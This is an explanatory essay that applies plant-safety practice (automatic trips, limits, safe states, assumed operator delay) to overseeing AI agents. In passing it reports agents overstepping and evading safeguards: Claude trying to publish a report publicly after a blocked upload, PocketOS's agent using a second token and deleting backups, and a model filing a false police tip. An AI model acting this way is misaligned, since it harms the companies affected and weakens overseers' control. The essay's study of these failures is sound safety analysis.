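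In a process engineer's terms, the classifier had a failure probability of 0.11, which reduces risk about ninefold. That is close to the tenfold reduction that engineers usually credit to an operator answering an alarm, and just short of the lowest grade of automatic trip. In another test, after Anthropic had strengthened it, the classifier missed 7 percent of artificial attacks. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that it missed 17 percent of real cases of agents overstepping in earlier tests, and that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions would have about four spurious trips. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

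Blocking an agent's tool is less final than closing a valve, because the agent keeps running and may look for another way to finish its task. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that too and asked the user what to do next.

Revoking an agent's credentials should cut it off from every system that accepts them. In 2026 guidance on AI agents, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommended software that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This works only if the other systems check permissions at every request. The agencies warn that some check only once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored result. It also fails if the agent has found a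 second token, as PocketOS's agent did.

Halting the agent's process prevents new decisions but doesn't stop work the agent has already handed to another computer. Some measurements at a laboratory like the Advanced Photon Source take hours and can run in the background. Du and colleagues therefore advise against reporting a job as cancelled until the service running it confirms that the job has stopped.

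### The safe state and the restart

An article on IET EngX, a British engineering institution's online community, describes a practical safe state for an office agent. The agent can no longer send, update or delete, but it can still summarise and draft while people take over those actions. The article advises companies to decide in advance who can trigger this mode and to rehearse it.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do harm. An agent moving customer records to a new database might have deleted the old copies but not yet written the new ones. The designer can prevent this by having the agent copy everything first and delete later, or by grouping the steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Grouping fails when a step involves an outside company's service. *Agent libOS* notes that a later accounting failure cannot undo an effect that has already happened elsewhere.

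The restart needs a rule because whatever caused the trip may still be there. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Du and colleagues add that after an interrupted request, an agent should check what the other system did before trying again. A payment service may have accepted a refund even though its reply never arrived, and an agent that repeated the request would refund the customer twice.

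### Repairing damage automatically

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested an automatic response that starts after an agent has done something harmful. After each step that uses a relevant tool, the agent compares the result with a written rule. Under one rule, the agent checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, checks for others and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

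The researchers gave risky tasks to three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote code, one controlled a simulated household robot and one used a web browser. Many tasks caused no incident, because the agent refused or wasn't capable enough. The totals below add up the researchers' separate risk categories.

| | Code | Household robot | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
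| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 | 143 | 44 |
| Contained and repaired | 122 of 122 repairable | 134 | 43 |
| Average time to check | 7 s | 9 s | 12 s |
| Average time to respond | 11 s | 22 s | 26 s |

The detection rates of 94 to 100 percent are higher than auto mode's, but the researchers had written the rules to match the risks in their test tasks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, the agents detected 85 percent of incidents in code, 96 percent with the robot and 89 percent in the browser.

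The other 445 coding incidents, 78 percent of the total, fell into categories that Xiao and colleagues treated as irreversible, such as deleting a sensitive file or posting one online. The system could not repair these and could only try to prevent a repeat. A faster check would not have solved this, because the check begins after the step has finished.

The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, some of which closely resembled dangerous ones. For instance, it let the robot put a potato in the microwave, but not a fork. With 85 tasks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5 percent. The checks also made safe tasks take 40 to 44 percent longer.

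A process engineer's more basic objection would be that the agent that caused the incident also decides whether there was one and carries out the repair, so a single misunderstanding could cause the incident, keep the agent from recognizing it, and spoil the repair. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent, mainly to save time. Using a separate model would also make the check more independent.

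### AI in industrial control systems

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in the systems that run power stations, water treatment plants and factories. CISA, the American cyber security agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries.

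The agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend performance and safety limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control may be the weaker fallback, since the agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run the plant without it.

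The agencies also want a person involved in active control decisions. That does not fit easily with their warning about speed, unless the process is slow enough or the AI has to wait for approval. The 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly says that agents can outpace human monitoring, yet recommends live monitoring by people. But it also tells designers to make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, which does not require anyone to react quickly. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Both documents are non-binding advice.

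A design for refuelling ships with hydrogen shows how a plant can use AI without relying on it for safety. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system trained to estimate the size of a leak and predict where the gas will spread. Operators could use the forecast to act early and avoid a costly shutdown. If they don't, and the hydrogen reaches the concentration at which it can burn, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves whatever the AI predicts.

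This arrangement fits the most cautious of six categories in a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which are still developing a formal standard. In that category, the AI plays no part in the safety function. However, the AI's forecast and the shutdown are not independent layers of protection, because they use the same hydrogen readings and a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

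### Pre-trade limits in securities markets

Stockbrokers have worked with automatic limits on fast software for more than a decade. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker's own checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worried that a computer malfunction or human error could spread through the markets at the speed of modern trading, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010).

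In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), brokers must have controls designed to keep out orders that

- exceed credit or capital limits set in advance;
- appear to be mistakes;
- break rules that apply before a trade;
- involve securities that the broker or customer may not trade.

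To catch mistakes, the SEC's proposal called for rejecting orders that had an unusual price or size or looked like duplicates (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes New Market Access Rule*). The SEC considered controls inadequate if they acted only after the trade or if anyone but the broker controlled them. Du and colleagues set much the same two requirements for an agent's limits.

The market access rule did not prevent the best-known failure of this kind. On 1 August 2012, a year after the rule took effect, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Each order could look ordinary, and Knight's automatic controls did not cover the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule, according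 to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

Knight's loss is a reason to check that a limit covers the total and every way the total can grow. It is weak evidence about how many errors the limits have stopped elsewhere, because news outlets rarely report rejected orders.

### A worked example: the refund agent

The numbers in this example are invented. A customer service agent develops a fault and issues a wrong $50 refund every two seconds. If nobody intervenes for 30 minutes, it makes

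1,800 ÷ 2 = 900 refunds,

which cost the company $45,000. A limit on the size of each refund would not help, because $50 is a normal amount. A cumulative limit of $2,000 a day stops the agent after

2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 refunds,

or about 80 seconds. The result depends on how the company sets the limit up.

| Design | Wrong refunds in 30 minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 900 | $45,000 |
| $2,000 a day | 40 | $2,000 |
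| $2,000 every 10 minutes, with automatic reset | 120 | $6,000 |
| Ten agents with the same fault, each with its own $2,000 limit | 400 | $20,000 |

The limit can also cause a spurious trip. If a product recall leads to 60 valid refunds in a day, the last 20 customers have to wait. *SPOQ* (2026), a method for coordinating coding agents, suggests a graduated limit that warns at 80 percent, slows the agent at 90 percent and halts it at 100 percent. Here the warning would come after 64 seconds. If the agent then slowed to one refund a minute from $1,800, it would halt about four minutes after the warning instead of 16 seconds after it. The company could still lose at most $2,000, and someone might have time to confirm that the refunds were valid and raise the limit.

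Just as a nuclear plant needs a reserve of cooling water, the refund agent also needs a period during which the company can still undo a refund. Suppose staff begin work 30 minutes after the halt and take 20 minutes to cancel the refunds. The first refund is about 51 minutes old when they finish. If the payment service holds each refund for two hours before sending the money, the company can cancel all 40. With a hold of only 30 minutes, the money for all 40 would already have been sent by the time staff began.

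Backups need sizing too. If the agent can also overwrite customer records, at no more than 5 megabytes a second, the old versions from a 30-minute window take up

5 × 1,800 = 9,000 megabytes,

or 9 gigabytes. Without a cap on the agent's speed, nobody could say how much storage was enough. The agent must not be able to delete the backups, as PocketOS's agent did. The company also has to keep them for longer than a fault is likely to stay hidden. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, and a company that kept backups for 30 days could not undo a change that went unnoticed for that long.

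Now suppose a different fault makes the agent put another customer's bank details in each refund confirmation email. It makes 20 correct refunds in a day, worth $1,000. The spending limit does not trip, because the amounts are correct. A limit on the number of emails would not trip either, and restoring a backup cannot recall an email that someone has read. Holding outgoing email for an hour would help only if something detected the mistake within that hour. A simple check that the bank details belong to the email's recipient would stop all 20 emails, but only if someone had anticipated this fault.

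## Should AI deployments assume that nobody will intervene in time?

A company that puts automatic limits on an agent must still decide how much to rely on its staff to handle what the limits miss. Practice at nuclear and process plants suggests three possible rules, listed here from least to most strict.

| Rule | Whom the company may count on | Nearest plant practice |
|---|---|---|
| *Evidence rule* | A person, if tests show that people act in time | American time tests, process alarms |
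| *Window rule* | Nobody for a set time after the first signal, with a longer time for worse harm | Britain's half hour |
| *No-intervention rule* | Nobody at any time | America's self-reliant plants |

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A clinic's booking agent develops a fault and wrongly cancels 4 appointments a minute. An alarm sounds after 3 minutes. Staff can rebook 100 patients on the same day, so the clinic sets its limit at 100 cancellations. In 95 percent of drills, staff stopped the agent within 12 minutes of the alarm, and they spent nearly all of that time working out what was wrong.

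Under the evidence rule the clinic can count on its staff, because the agent would make at most

(3 + 12) × 4 = 60 cancellations

in 95 percent of cases. Under the window rule, with a window of 30 minutes, the total is

(3 + 30) × 4 = 132,

and the design fails. It passes if the clinic slows the agent to three cancellations a minute, which makes 99. For chemotherapy appointments the clinic might choose a window of two hours, and the agent could then cancel no more than one every 74 seconds.

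Neither design meets the no-intervention rule, because someone still has to stop the agent and rebook the patients. The booking system could meet it by keeping each cancelled slot reserved, holding back the message to the patient, and reinstating the appointment unless a person confirms the cancellation.

A longer window for worse harm adds margin where a mistake would do more damage. It doesn't mean staff are expected to respond more slowly, since Oak Ridge's crews responded fastest to the most dangerous malfunction they faced.

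### The case for giving people no credit

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made the basic argument for automatic action in a 2000 paper on which tasks to automate and how far. The newsletter article *Tech History* quotes their explanation of why a reactor's control rods drop automatically in some faults: "the operator cannot reliably respond in time to avoid an accident." Automatic emergency braking in cars follows the same reasoning, since a driver may have only a few hundred milliseconds to react.

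When harm takes seconds, this argument leads to automatic protection under all three rules. Even the evidence rule would have required it for PocketOS's nine-second deletion, because no drill could have shown that staff would stop the deletion. The rules give different results when a person has perhaps 20 minutes to respond. The argument then favours the evidence rule, because the argument depends on whether the operator can respond.

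In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a think tank report on military technology, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued more broadly that keeping humans in the loop was "of little and declining benefit" and that designers should plan for failures from the start. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, based partly on an interview with Danzig, adds that someone who gets all their information from a machine isn't an independent check on it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet as hostile. The operator did not intervene in time to stop it from firing, and both of the jet's crew members died.

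A supervisor who depends on an agent's account of its own work is hardly better off after waiting 30 minutes if that account is wrong. Danzig's argument therefore weakens the case for the window rule, which relies on people being useful once the window ends. It also weakens the case for the evidence rule, unless the drills include mistaken accounts from the agent, but it does not affect the no-intervention rule.

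People may also fail to use a working stop control within reach. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how to halt dangerous systems, describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Trained professionals hesitate too, and pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

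Two escalator accidents suggest that a company applying the evidence rule should test people who are not expecting trouble, which Oak Ridge's simulator could not do. The accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, however.

An untested estimate of human response time can be worse than no estimate. According to *Tech History*, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unexpected activation of a flight control system on the 737 MAX within three seconds, and the American regulator approved the figure. Pilots could not do it reliably, and two crashes killed 346 people. This supports the evidence rule. The other two rules would require evidence that people can respond reliably only after the window had ended, or not at all.

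Some recent writing on AI raises similar doubts about human intervention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a human in the loop "often impractical", sometimes because decisions come too quickly, and warns that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers objected, among other things, that the case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what the overseers would do. A nuclear regulator would probably have asked for the same details before counting on an operator to act.

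*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four things a reviewer needs for oversight to be real: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the result. PocketOS's founder lacked time. Anthropic's staff had authority over the model that sent the false police tip, but they did not notice the evidence for 72 days. A longer window would not have helped in either case.

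### Plant safety applied to AI agents

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 apply plant safety rules to AI agents, and most that do are about agents inside plants. *GURU* (2026) describes agents for a small transportable reactor that may have no crew on site and no working command link. If an action would break a hard limit, or the reactor leaves its safe range, conventional protection takes over and the system alerts a supervisor, but the reactor's safety does not depend on a reply.

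*OperAItor* (2026) tests an AI operator on a simulated chemical process. The AI can change some of the plant's targets and start equipment, such as a spare pump when the main one trips, but it cannot override the SIS. *NuHF Claw* (2026), on nuclear control rooms, rejects giving an agent unrestricted power to act, on the grounds that this would violate defence in depth. Its design leaves the final decision to the human operator. This is compatible with all three rules, because the safety case need not depend on that decision.

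For ordinary software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes an approach close to a plant designer's. An accountable person decides in advance which actions an agent may take at full speed, and within what bounds. Those actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the agent can't take it.

This removes the need to stop the agent quickly, but someone still has to notice a bad action and reverse it. If a company needs up to 6 hours to notice and 2 to respond, the action has to stay reversible for at least 8 hours. The proposal therefore fits the evidence rule or the window rule better than the no-intervention rule. Unlike British regulators, it does not set a standard number of minutes.

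### Faults that nobody has listed

A nuclear safety case is strong partly because it rests on a list of design basis events, and nobody can write a comparable list for an AI agent. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents come from broken parts in systems that behave predictably and do not learn. An AI system can cause harm even when every component works as intended.

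This weakens the evidence rule most, because staff can only practise for faults that someone has imagined. The clinic's staff might respond well to a run of cancellations but badly to an agent that quietly books patients with the wrong specialist. Under the window rule, the clinic doesn't have to predict how staff will respond, but it still has to calculate the harm that could build up before anyone acts. Under the no-intervention rule, it has to calculate that harm with no end time.

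Designers can address much of this problem by limiting what an agent can do, regardless of why it acts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limits on how long agents may run, how many may run at once and how often they may call other services. Barrett and colleagues start their analysis from the losses people want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then work back to possible causes. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, whether through a misunderstanding, a software bug or an attack.

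Limits on an agent are an incomplete answer, because it can cause some kinds of harm without exceeding any of them. An agent may have to send email to do its job, and a single email can reveal a customer's bank details. For such tasks, a company can't honestly claim to meet the no-intervention rule unless it has an automatic check for that kind of harm or accepts the loss.

### When stopping does harm

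A plant designer who doesn't count on operators to act needs an automatic action that leaves the plant safe, but for some tasks stopping is dangerous. Perez points out that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release the halt was meant to prevent, so engineers plan the shutdown sequence in advance.

Handing control back to a person can be worse than letting the automation continue. On Air France flight 447, a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot and unexpectedly gave the pilots control. According to Breaking Defense, the junior pilot pulled up until the plane stalled, killing all 228 people on board. The automatic response depended on a person taking over at once, so it would have failed both the window rule and the no-intervention rule. Under the evidence rule, the designers would have needed tests with pilots who did not expect to take over.

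A stop can also be too broad. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It did not finish restoring access until 1 July.

These cases are a reason to design the stop more carefully. They don't make it safer to count on a person, who could also stop the system at the wrong moment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests tracing which of an agent's planned steps depend on one another, so that the system can hold a risky step and continue with those that don't depend on it. At the clinic, the agent could keep sending reminders while its cancellations are on hold.

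A few tasks, such as balancing supply on a power grid, can't be paused safely. For these, a company would need a second system to take over. Without one, it can't meet the no-intervention rule, and it can meet the window rule only if the task can safely go unattended until someone arrives.

### Safeguards less dependable than a pressure switch

One objection to assuming that nobody will intervene in time is that automatic protection for AI agents is too weak to replace a person. A pressure switch compares one measurement with one limit, but an AI classifier has to judge what an action means. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode let through 11 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

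But the people in the same test let through 86 percent. A company applying the evidence rule would have to credit each safeguard with its measured performance, which favours the classifier. The two stricter rules don't allow the company to rely on people to catch what the classifier misses, so it would also need simpler protections, such as spending limits, read-only access and delayed deletion.

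Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes a related argument for keeping imperfect safeguards. If a person spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI spots 70 percent, the chance that both miss one is

0.20 × 0.30 = 6 percent.

The figure is 15 percent with a tired person who spots only half. Radpour describes an AI that checks people's work in a laboratory, but the arithmetic also applies to a person checking an agent. On this view, the no-intervention rule wastes a useful layer of protection.

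The calculation assumes that the person and the AI tend to miss different things, and Anthropic's test suggests otherwise. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they should have stopped about

116 × 0.136 ≈ 16

of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they stopped six. Commands that got past the classifier also tended to get past people. A company that multiplied the two failure rates would overstate its protection, as an analyst does who credits the same operator twice.

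Britain's nuclear practice offers a way to keep Radpour's extra layer. Designers leave early operator action out of the design test but include a realistic estimate of it in the probability study. A company could likewise test the limits it sets on an AI agent assuming no human help, then estimate how much its staff reduce the remaining risk.

Unlike a valve, an agent may also work around a safeguard to finish its task. Perez proposes putting the stop in controls that the agent can't alter, disable or bypass. All three rules depend on this, because a person's stop command also fails if the agent can evade it.

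### One number for many tasks

Agents do such varied work that no single period of assumed human inaction could suit both a deletion that takes seconds and a false report that causes harm weeks later. Britain's nuclear regulator faces a milder version of this problem and allows exceptions, such as for a crane driver who can see a fault and stop at once. But most of the plants it regulates have a control room, trained crews and alarms, while many companies that use agents have none of these.

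The objection applies only to the window rule, because under the evidence rule the company works out a time for each task, and the no-intervention rule sets no time. Supporters of a window can reply that it is a minimum, and that setting it by severity already allows for differences between tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar recommendation for human decisions in general, that they should be matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

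A useful scale would have to account for how long the harm stays reversible as well as how severe it is. Deleting a company's database is severe, but if the cloud provider holds the deletion for 48 hours, staff have that long to notice. A wrong email to one customer is usually less severe, but nobody can take it back once the customer has read it.

Hidden harm is harder to deal with. If the window starts at the first signal, as in Britain, it never starts for a fault that nobody notices. A company could meet a 30-minute window and still leave a false police tip in place for 72 days. It would also need a limit on detection time, or protection that works without detection.

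The Singapore Consensus would let companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Plants, with good reason, don't shorten the half hour even when a reactor has run well for years. A reliable agent makes fewer errors, but its record doesn't show how quickly anyone would respond to its next error.

### Removing the people

If a company's safety case gives no credit for human intervention, the company may decide it doesn't need to pay people to be ready to intervene. *Tech History* gives two examples of staffing costs driving automation. New York City automated its traffic lights in the 1920s, which let it reassign all but 500 of its 6,000 traffic officers and save $12.5 million. In 2009, a US Air Force planning document estimated that patrols needing 570 pilots would need only 150 if each pilot controlled several aircraft.

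Supporters of the rule can reply that operators still have a role even if the safety case doesn't count on them. The operators at Davis-Besse restored the water supply after failures that the plant's designers had not planned for. Automatic limits on an agent will also miss some faults, and someone has to repair the damage and decide when to restart. A sensible company would keep people for this work, but the no-intervention rule doesn't require it to. The NRC has relaxed operator licensing at self-reliant plants because their safety cases don't depend on the operators.

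People who stay to monitor an automated system may lose the skills they need to intervene. Bainbridge (1983) observed that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring an automated process may now be inexperienced. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer in the same way.

Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous errors a year and its supervisors miss one in ten, so that one error a year does harm. A better version makes only one dangerous error a year, but the supervisors now get so little practice that they miss half. The harm falls to

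1 × 0.5 = 0.5 errors a year.

The agent has become ten times safer, but the whole arrangement is only twice as safe.

This problem affects the evidence rule most, because old drill results may no longer describe the current staff. But the rule also has an advantage, because a company that wants credit for its staff has to keep them and keep testing them. Under either of the stricter rules, a regulator that wanted companies to keep their staff would have to require staffing and training separately. Airlines faced the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator told them to have pilots practise flying by hand.

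Cost affects this choice too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main attraction, working by itself. Automation also has costs, and the NRC declined to require more of it in American reactors partly because the estimated benefit was too small. Adding a spending limit to software is usually much cheaper than fitting a valve to a reactor, but redesigning a business so that every harmful action is reversible may not be cheaper.

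### What laws and companies ask for

Current laws and company policies mostly try to ensure that a person can stop an AI system, but they rarely require evidence that anyone would do so in time.

| Source | Main demand | Role of human action |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer can interrupt a high-risk system | Preserves the ability to act |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The company using the system suspends it if there is reason to think it poses a risk | Relies on people, with no set response time |
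| Microsoft's draft code | A model accepts shutdown and does not work around rules | Preserves the ability to act |
| Satya Nadella | An authorised person can always stop a model | Preserves the ability to act |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill | Developers can shut systems down, and the government can order it | Relies on officials after an incident |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify what evidence should lead someone to press the button. A provider that counts the button as protection relies on someone pressing it in time, but the article sets no time limit for doing so.

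The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Many office and coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

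*AI Agents Under EU Law* reads the Act more strictly for actions that can't be undone, such as payments and changes to live databases. If these would leave an unacceptable risk, reviewing them afterwards is not enough, and the provider needs measures such as confirmation beforehand. An agent that waits for confirmation does no harm while nobody answers, so the person doesn't have to respond quickly. But this safeguard still depends on the person's judgement, which can be weak, as it was for the testers who approved most of Anthropic's dangerous commands.

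Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that models would have to accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Requiring a model to fail the task would limit harm without anyone stepping in. But this depends on the model behaving as trained, so a process engineer would not count it as an independent protection layer. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

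In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. That would give the company the equivalent of a nuclear plant's control room, but it would not show how much damage the agent could do before someone stopped it.

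Preserving the ability to stop is still worthwhile, because many systems lack it. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of them nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was usually missing, except in cases of agents and physical harm, which usually lacked the technical means. Only seven of the 40 laws, standards and company frameworks that Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement to stop a system or make it stoppable.

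Some researchers propose AI chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. With hourly renewal, an agent that depended on these chips could run for at most an hour after the last renewal. This is closer to the no-intervention rule than a stop button is, because the chips stop if nobody acts. But an hourly limit would not prevent a nine-second deletion, and whoever renews the authorisation might do so every time without checking.
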